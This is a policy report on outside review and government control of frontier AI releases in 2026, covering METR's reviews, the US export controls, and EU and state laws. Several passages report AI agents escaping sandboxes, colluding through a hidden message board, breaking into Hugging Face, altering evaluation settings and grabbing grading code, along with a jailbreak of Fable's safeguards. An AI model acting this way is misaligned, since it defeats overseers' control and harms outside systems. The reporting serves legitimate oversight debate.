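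Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reported an improvement in Mythos 5.2's behaviour, and Help Net Security gave the figures in November 2026. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, the model used files or credentials from outside in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5. Claude Opus 5.5, a less capable model that Anthropic had released in September, had already reached 3.3 per cent, so most of the improvement predated Mythos 5.2.

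In August, Anthropic acknowledged that its models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believed, that abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as models grew, that evaluation awareness might be more common than it thought, and that some harmful behaviour might appear only in situations it hadn't tested. In November it added that Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which made its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

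UK AISI and METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, each tested a version of the model before release. METR examined only how much the model could contribute to AI research. METR (2026) used remote access to the model, a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher, and recorded its observations on 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release. It thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development. Anthropic didn't pay for the work, but it could edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

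METR's test therefore provides little evidence about whether the model would sabotage anything. The closest thing to an outside check of that argument was the review of the August report that METR published three weeks before the release.

Mowshowitz, the blogger who had signed the Statement on Superintelligence, tentatively accepted the low rating for misalignment. But in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) he complained that such assessments come down to "vibes", because Anthropic gathers a lot of data without saying what result would cross a threshold. He disagreed with the separate decision that the model had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

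Anthropic defines its models as crossing the threshold if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. They also cross it if the overall rate of AI progress doubles and automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason, so faster work inside one company isn't enough. Anthropic revised this second test in July 2026 to make clear that steady progress wouldn't count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. It reasoned that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement. The definition is coherent, but it also affects when Anthropic must get an outside review. Unless the Trust asks for one, Anthropic's policy requires it only when a risk report has significant redactions and covers a model over the threshold, and Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed it.

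### What METR could see and say

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with the company that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR saw drafts with and without redactions. It also had an unredacted report for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, and found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, though some parts needed more analysis.

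The sharpest disagreement came in May 2026. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* said that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion, though METR did not necessarily think the risk was high. If METR had been the certifier and Anthropic had carried the burden of proof, Anthropic would not have met it. By May, customers had already been using Opus 4.6 for about three months.

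METR's access has varied widely. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions. Anthropic has since announced wider access for independent evaluators.

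For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers saw much more internal information. They could publish their main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. They had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether their findings depended on them, which is useful because readers at least know how much they are taking on trust. This right mattered less for METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from exceptions marked in that report, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions.

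METR could not have blocked the release of any of these models. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, and outside reviewers have 30 days to comment on a risk report. Risk reports follow their own timetable rather than the release schedule. METR doesn't claim to certify the models. In its summary for Opus 5.5, METR (2026) wrote that it had not set out to verify whether Anthropic complied with its own thresholds.

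A reviewer without a veto can still influence a company by threatening to embarrass it, and METR has shown that it will publish criticism. The auditors in Gujarat depended on fees from the companies they audited, whereas METR doesn't depend on fees from Anthropic. But it does depend on Anthropic to invite it, and the laboratory experiment on auditors suggests that who chooses the assessor matters more than who pays.

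### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI had assumed that the agents were isolated from one another. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 of them had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored, rather than at stealing the answers.

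OpenAI said five agents also built on the work of others to run commands on the company's own research computers. It said they changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", and California later sued the company over its safeguards.

Safety frameworks focus on what happens after testing. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards against severe harm before deployment for models whose dangerous abilities reach the High level, but it requires them during development only for models that reach the Critical level. Hacking tests normally take place before deployment, and testers often remove a model's safeguards to see what it can do. Preventing harm then depends on isolating the model, and the agents got around that isolation.

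The message board also weakens any conclusions from the test. Agents that share information are not independent trials, so good behaviour from 1,200 of them would have been much weaker evidence than it appeared. Testing agents one at a time would also have provided less assurance than it appeared to, since it couldn't show what hundreds of them would do together.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic made a false assumption about isolation. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The same outside partner had built all four tests.

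Anthropic found three of the incidents by having AI search about 141,000 transcripts. The search left out a group of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic noticed them only in August, while collecting material for METR. They contained the fourth incident, which had happened in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

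The January incident happened before METR reviewed the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 in March, but neither the company nor its reviewers knew about it then. Even an unredacted report can reveal only what the company has noticed. METR later requested raw transcripts, which exposed something that a careful reading of the report could not have.

This shows that OpenAI and Anthropic were too confident about the conditions in which they tested their models, and Anthropic was right to raise its risk rating as a result. It doesn't prove that either company was wrong to release a particular model. Having a government run the tests wouldn't automatically have solved the problem. UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on in the exercise in which Mythos 5 attacked real targets, as was its normal practice at the time. Anthropic says UK AISI has since stopped doing so.

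### Should developers decide for themselves?

The strongest argument for letting developers decide is that they know the most about their systems. Anthropic's employees know how they trained each model and can search hundreds of millions of transcripts. Outside reviewers depend on what the developer provides. Before the release of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and had ten business days to run a few tests of its own.

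Critics can accept that developers know their systems best and still want someone else to decide whether the risks are manageable. A drug company knows more about its drug than the FDA does, which is a good reason to make the company produce the evidence, but not to let it judge whether the evidence is sufficient. Stelling and colleagues think current frameworks work better as tools for companies to improve their own risk management than as a way to hold them to account. They worry that commercial pressure may override safety where no one independent can intervene.

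The companies' second argument is about speed. METR published summaries of its tests on Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 within ten weeks. The first two were only three weeks apart, which is less than the 30 days Anthropic gives outside reviewers. A thorough review can take far longer, and DeepMind's reviewers spent three months on one safety case. But the certifier wouldn't have to start again with every model. Anthropic itself suggests that one analysis could cover a broad category of models, so reviewers would only need to examine what had changed.

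The third argument is security. A full safety case may describe how to get around safeguards or how to train a better model. Anthropic said its October redactions were meant to keep confidential information from helping other AI developers. These concerns are a good reason not to publish everything, but a weaker reason to keep the evidence from a certifier, since METR has already seen much of it in confidence.

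Anthropic's policy says the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry would probably be for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate. The company agrees with its critics on this, the most important point. Such a system would require a law or an agreement among rivals, but Anthropic could make a smaller change on its own. It already says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a risk report, and that it may require this later. If it also delayed the release until they had considered the report, the directors would at least know about a disagreement like the one in May before customers had the model.

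## How the US government decided on model releases in 2026

In the summer of 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, then let the company bring them back, and persuaded OpenAI to delay a third. No law specified how officials should make such decisions, and they never published a standard that a model had to meet.

US officials became involved in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company offered it only to selected organisations. Over the following weeks, officials worked out a policy for such models with Anthropic's help, and President Trump signed it on 2 June.

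### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to create secret tests of hacking ability and to choose a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects American ones, decides which models qualify. Officials also had to design a voluntary scheme in which a developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

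Under the order, the scheme does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so nobody formally carries a burden of proof. A developer can stay out, or take part and release its model after 30 days whatever the tests found. The order sets no deadline for telling a developer whether its model qualifies. It also creates no legally enforceable rights, so a developer couldn't rely on it to challenge a mistake in court.

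The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order leaves "covered frontier model" undefined. Reviews could also miss dangers if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria were too narrow or if 30 days was too short. The criteria are narrow by design, because the tests cover only hacking. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside the scheme.

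### The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Like the later 5.2 versions, they were the same model with different levels of safeguards, and only Fable was available to everyone. US officials had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had also approved the release.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model in any country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

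Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The regulation he cited lets the Commerce Department demand a licence when it finds an "unacceptable risk" of such use. That was the only standard the government stated, and the department alone decided whether it was met.

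Lawyers doubted that the regulation covered use of these models over the internet, since customers never receive a copy. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes three earlier opinions in which the department said that remote use of software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department didn't already have that power. One customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

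### What prompted them

The evidence came from researchers at Amazon, who had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. The two sides disagree about how serious it was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the researchers got Fable to find some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the exploit code.

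If Anthropic is right, the jailbreak got past Fable's safeguards without giving attackers anything new, and the net loss L in the threshold formula would be close to zero. The Commerce Department couldn't get around this by withdrawing the rival models too, because one of them was Chinese. But Anthropic had billions of dollars of business at stake, which is a reason to be cautious about its claim. Outsiders had also needed only three days to find a way past its safeguards, and an official could reasonably worry about what they would find next. Settling the matter would require reading Amazon's report.

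Anthropic's conduct also seems to have influenced the decision. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness", and a source familiar with the government's calls told Fox Business that Anthropic had brushed off its concerns. A source close to Anthropic said that officials gave no details in their first call and simply asked the company to withdraw Fable within 90 minutes. A developer's willingness to fix problems is relevant to safety, since a careless developer will leave more flaws open. But it is separate from whether the model could help a foreign intelligence service, the risk named in the letter.

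It is unclear who assessed that risk. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's testing body. S&P Global (2026) reports that other departments did not review the decision, although they would have reviewed a licence application. Kessler said the law did not require such a review.

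### What ended them

On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. He had determined that suitable safeguards were in place, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, 18 days after imposing the controls on both models, he withdrew them.

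Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of attempts. It also made the model less useful by blocking more harmless programming requests. But if each attempt had a 1 per cent chance of success, somebody who tried 69 times would have an even chance of getting through at least once, unless Anthropic noticed and closed the account. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, computing power for joint research and help writing a common standard.

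Officials haven't said which of these changed their minds. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought the old safeguards were that strong, the new classifier can't fully explain the government's change of mind. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* also found it unclear what had satisfied the government.

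On the day of the order, Anthropic warned in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that if one narrow jailbreak justified withdrawing a model, no frontier developer could release anything. Nobody knows how to make a model that resists every jailbreak, so that standard would delay releases indefinitely. Officials evidently didn't apply it for long, since they let Fable return while jailbreaks were still possible. Anthropic bore the burden of proof for those 18 days, but officials never said publicly what it had to prove.

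### GPT-5.6

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, after the company had spent a month showing it to officials. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had made such a request before a launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer" (Stan, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, 2026).

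The limited preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies. By then OpenAI had reported in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the most powerful version had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, and some of the components of an attack, but hadn't built a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore judged it to be below the Critical level in its own framework. The company complied with the government's request but said the arrangement shouldn't become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who defend computer systems, among others.

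CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the government had given OpenAI the "green light", and the company released the model to the public two days later. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 8 July, a White House official objected to the description of a "green light": "No such permission is required or granted." But a week earlier Lutnick had written that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

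| Decision | Who decided | Who carried the burden | Stated standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Lutnick | The government, but it had only to satisfy itself | "Unacceptable risk" that foreign military intelligence would use them |
| Partial return of Mythos 5, 26 June | Lutnick | Anthropic | Appropriate safeguards, without details |
| End of the controls, 30 June | Lutnick | Anthropic | None beyond a fresh look at the same risk |
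| Limited preview of GPT-5.6, 26 June | OpenAI, at the request of two White House offices | OpenAI, for each customer | None |
| Public release of GPT-5.6, 9 July | OpenAI, according to the White House | Officially nobody | None |

The last row is the hardest to fill in. OpenAI said the government supported a wide release unless the extra tests raised concerns, which would put the burden of proof on the testers. But OpenAI had just watched the government shut down its main rival's best models, so refusing even a voluntary request was risky. Kessler made the threat fairly plain at the July hearing, when he said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the route in the executive order.

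### The secret framework

Both companies hoped that the framework required by the June order would replace these improvised decisions. The White House finished the framework in early August and showed it to companies on 4 August, but refused to publish it. The order had made the tests and the threshold secret, but not the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official who said the government wouldn't necessarily "broadcast" something just because it was unclassified.

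Even the companies in the room had trouble keeping track of the framework's contents, because they couldn't scan or photograph the final document and were essentially working from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 9 September. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders didn't know about it, including which models it covered and whether developers could share them with other governments.

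In another Axios *Scoop* (2026), from August, people briefed on the meetings said that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state of the art". It leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, and has no process for telling the public about incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

Leaving out open models is the opposite of what decision theory implies, because nobody can reverse their release, whereas Anthropic switched Fable off in an evening. If officials thought open models weren't yet capable enough to matter, a capability threshold would have excluded them anyway and begun to cover them as they improved.

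The government has good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train on them. But it could still publish what the tests cover, the pass mark, the procedure and the consequences of failing. A drug company knows before a trial what result the FDA will want, whereas an AI developer doesn't know whether its next model will need a review until somebody with a security clearance tells it. Dean Ball, the policy writer who criticised the Statement on Superintelligence, added that most employees at AI companies have no clearance, so the people training a model may not know whether the rules apply to it.

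Smaller companies also objected to the framework's secrecy. In August Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry knew neither the thresholds nor which "trusted partners" would get the best models early. Critics from both left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argued that the secrecy favoured the large companies that had read the framework. Stigler's theory of capture would predict this advantage, but so far it is only a plausible suspicion, because no one has pointed to a small developer that lost a customer or delayed a model because of the framework.

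### Licensing without a law

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, thinks this amounts to a licensing system that Congress never authorised. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, it warns that a president could secretly give one party's election committee early access to a new model and deny it to the other, or hold back a company's model while approving one from a rival in which his family had invested. It wants Congress to let the government restrict dangerous models temporarily, as long as the government publishes its reasons and its decisions can be challenged in court.

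Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, made a similar point without assuming bad motives. In the Chinese news report *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), she said that a developer has no real room to refuse once the White House sees a security risk in its model. The report also notes that the White House had put no single office in charge. Five Democratic senators asked what standards officials used and why they had restricted Anthropic's models.

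Many people suspected that the government restricted Anthropic out of a grudge. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Defense Department had then labelled the company a "supply-chain risk". Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic. Two weeks later the government restricted OpenAI too, which counts against the simplest version of this theory. But OpenAI got a request before its launch, while Anthropic got an order after its launch, with a threat of criminal penalties. Hostility could explain the difference, and so could the timing or the way each company responded to the government. Nobody can show political abuse here by a test as strict as the one Carpenter and Moss set for capture.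 But without a published standard, nobody can check whether officials treated similar models alike, so abuse can't be ruled out either.

The administration's security argument is stronger than its procedure. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Before such a model becomes widely available, it makes sense to let power companies and banks use it to repair their systems. Congress had passed no law covering this, so officials used the powers they could find. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the controls may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them.

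Some people welcomed the government's involvement. Anthropic thinks officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and it complained in June that the government's process didn't meet that standard. The policy researcher Samuel Hammond was glad of the executive order and worried less than his colleague Ball that it would grow into licensing. But he wanted CAISI to lead the testing because it is a civilian body that works more openly than the NSA. Some supporters of testing didn't support the controls, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift them.

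Supporters can point out that officials and companies finished both reviews within weeks, which partly answers the objection that outside certification is too slow for AI. The government also showed that it could stop a frontier model within hours, provided the model ran on servers the developer controlled.

There is much less evidence that the reviews were any good. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so officials had considered only two new models by the end of July, and they eventually let both go ahead. Even if neither ever does serious harm, the calculation behind the rule of three gives 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than 78 per cent of such approvals will go wrong. We also can't know what would have happened if Fable had stayed online in June. And since no refusal lasted, we can't tell from these cases whether the government would hold out against a large developer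 for a year, as the FDA sometimes does.

### The dispute over British tests

In September the Office of the National Cyber Director, which had also helped to delay GPT-5.6, asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. An official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and gave another reason, "Because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before that model launched in June.

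This decision only set an order of precedence. It involved no finding about any model, so no burden or standard of proof applied. A short head start for American systems is easy to defend, but it could become long enough to exclude the British from testing before release. Rival assessors are most useful when they can disagree in time to make a difference, as foreign regulators did when they grounded the 737 MAX without waiting for the FAA. The British exclusion didn't last, at least for Anthropic, since UK AISI tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release in November.

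### The September commitments and December deadlines

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. They promised to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, to give the responsible staff enough authority to stop models from hacking into systems, to accept outside assessments, and to have an independent board committee review progress.

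President Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that he announced no means of enforcing it and praised the industry's "self-policing". The New York Times had just reported that OpenAI ignored security concerns its staff had raised months before the Hugging Face break-in. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the agreement as a start. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

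The commitment had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on them with the Super Intelligence Force, a government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026) lists the deadlines in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| What each company has promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| A safety-monitoring team of its own | 31 December 2026 |
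| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for technical controls on its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Its own minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| If possible, a first compliance review by independent directors | 31 January 2027 |

These deadlines are easier to check than the September promises, since a company either has an auditor on 1 January or doesn't. But they apply to setting up the arrangements, not to proving that a model is safe. A company could meet its deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who reports a year later, because there is no date for finishing an audit. Each company also writes its own minimum standards, so the six companies could pass different tests. The companies have not stated a level of risk at which they would hold a model back.

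The company also hires the auditor, which led to false reports in Gujarat until someone other than the audited company chose the auditor. The government could have asked to appoint the auditors, or at least to approve them, as Anthropic's trust can when it orders an outside review. Members of Congress have proposed bills that would make approval a legal requirement. Under the December agreement, companies face no penalty for missing a deadline and have not promised to delay releasing a model that their auditor calls unsafe.

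## What AI laws and bills require to be shown, and by whom

Neither the June executive order nor the December commitments legally require a developer to prove anything about a model. Several statutes do impose duties, and by early December 2026 members of Congress had made three serious proposals for more. But no European or American law in force requires a developer to get approval before releasing a frontier model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on a milder approach, in which developers publish safety frameworks and follow them.

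### Europe's acceptance test

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These developers must assess and reduce the risks, but the Act sets no level at which a risk becomes too high. A code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 sets out a procedure for doing so. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that refuses, as Meta did, must show the Commission that it complies in some other way.

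Under the code's safety chapter, the developer first identifies its model's systemic risks, which must include loss of control, harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each risk, it normally defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that its own model hasn't reached. It explains which tiers it would accept and why, and leaves a safety margin in case its tests or safeguards are worse than it thinks. It may keep developing, selling or using the model only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable".

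The developer decides whether its model's risks are manageable. Before release, it sends its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, but it doesn't have to wait for approval. The code also asks for outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified.

Two developers could follow this procedure with equally capable models and reach different answers. If the first sets its limit at helping a novice make a known pathogen, and the second at helping an expert design a new one, a model that can do only the former has reached only the first company's limit. The AI Office could object that the second company's tiers were inappropriate, but it would have to make that case itself. To order a developer to reduce a risk, the Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern"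 based on its own evaluation. It can also restrict or recall a model, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The burden of proof is therefore split much as it is for chemicals in Europe. The developer must produce a justification, and the authorities must show that the justification is inadequate. The code still goes further than any American state law, because it requires a developer to decide whether the risk is acceptable and to stop if it isn't.

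### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

California nearly adopted a stricter rule in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. By that summer, the bill required a developer to provide "reasonable assurance" that its model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It also required the developer to certify its compliance to a new state agency under penalty of perjury.

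In August legislators changed "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". They also removed the perjury penalty and the new agency, and limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred. Anthropic had asked for several of these changes in July.

Reasonable assurance is about the model, while reasonable care is about the developer's conduct. Suppose a company runs every test it knows and installs every safeguard it can afford, but still thinks there is a 1 in 50 chance of a critical harm. It doesn't have reasonable assurance, but it may well have taken reasonable care, because a court would compare its conduct with that of a careful company.

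American courts often explain reasonable care with a formula from Judge Learned Hand. Under it, a company is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent on average. If a safeguard reduces the chance of a $10 billion accident by 1 in 10,000, it is worth $1 million. A careful company would pay $800,000 for it but needn't pay $2 million. Britain's "as low as reasonably practicable" rule would probably require the safeguard at either price, because $2 million is not grossly disproportionate to the $1 million benefit.

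The change in wording mattered less than the change in timing that came with it. Reasonable assurance never meant certainty, and the final bill still prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. A court could also decide that releasing a dangerous model was careless in itself. Neither version required the state to approve a model before release, but the earlier bill made a developer vouch for its model at the start, while the later one left the state to prove carelessness, usually after something had gone wrong.

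Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", but objected that the bill singled out models for their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for something risky. He then asked a group of experts for advice, which led to a different kind of law.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and report serious incidents within 15 days. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks. The attorney general can seek penalties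 of up to $1 million per violation.

The law does not limit how much risk a developer may take. A company could write in its framework that it would accept a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe, which would be alarming but legal. The state would have to show that the company broke its own rules or misled people about them.

*Trust but Verify*, a 2026 report by Ziosi, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment and others, defends this design on the grounds that legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait leave people exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management but requires them to disclose evidence that the state can check and legislators can use when writing later laws. But companies keep releasing models while California learns, unlike in Arrow and Fisher's example, where the land stays undeveloped until the landowner knows more.

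The Carnegie report also illustrates how small the pool of experts is. One of its writers has since moved to the California office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who was on its advisory group, has joined OpenAI.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2025, which would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition of amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the law close to SB 53. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours, and a higher penalty for repeated violations, up to $3 million.

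The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the core of the California, New York and Illinois laws. California and New York let a developer decide whether to use outside assessors, but require it to disclose how much it used them. Illinois also requires large developers to have an independent auditor check whether they follow their own frameworks. This gives the state evidence that doesn't come from the developer alone, but a developer can pass the audit by following a framework that commits it to very little.

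| Law | Standard | Who carries the burden | Who judges | If the developer falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code | Risks "determined to be acceptable" | The developer must justify its decision, and the Commission must justify stepping in | The developer, then the Commission | Fines of up to 3 per cent of turnover, restriction or recall |
| California's SB 53 | The developer follows its published framework | The state | The developer, then a court | Up to $1 million per violation |
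| New York's law | Much the same | The state | The developer, then a court | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois's law | Much the same, with an outside audit | The state | The developer and its auditor, then a court | Civil penalties |
| California's SB 1047, as vetoed | "Reasonable care" to prevent unreasonable risks of critical harm | The state | A court | Penalties, mostly after harm, or an order to stop |

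A company with $10 billion in annual revenue would face a maximum fine of $300 million in Europe and $1 million per violation in California. Publicity may matter more to such a company than the Californian penalty.

Many safety groups consider transparency inadequate. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and others asked Senate leaders to "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards, and to require independent audits. The Future of Life Institute, whose 2023 letter had left "we" undefined, also signed this request for the government to write the rules.

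### The FRONTIER Act

Congress's main attempt at a federal AI framework started in June 2026 as a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026), a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, thought it the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but judged it harmful overall because it would override so many state laws. The override would have lasted three years and covered state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Seven weeks after the draft appeared, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.

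The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires a developer to reduce risk enough that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", given the probability and size of each. This standard is unusually explicit and very close to the rule pB > (1 − p)L. The Office of Lori Trahan (2026) describes it as the benchmark for outside assessments.

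It also has that rule's weaknesses. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $20 billion and might cause $1 trillion of damage. If the chance of damage is 1 per cent, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes, but at 3 per cent the expected loss is $30 billion and it fails. No current test can reliably distinguish a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe from a 3 per cent one. The bill also doesn't specify whose benefits count, so a developer could try to include its own profits.

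A private verifier licensed by the Commerce Department would apply the standard. Only developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one. The verifier would report at least every six months and cover internal use as well as releases. After each report, the developer would have 14 days to explain how it planned to fix any problems, and the verifier would have another seven days to judge whether the plan was good enough.

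The bill sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, give it access or file reports, but none for failing the test itself. Later regulations could make some corrections compulsory. The commerce secretary could stop a model only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", so a model whose risks exceeded its benefits could stay on sale if the danger wasn't imminent.

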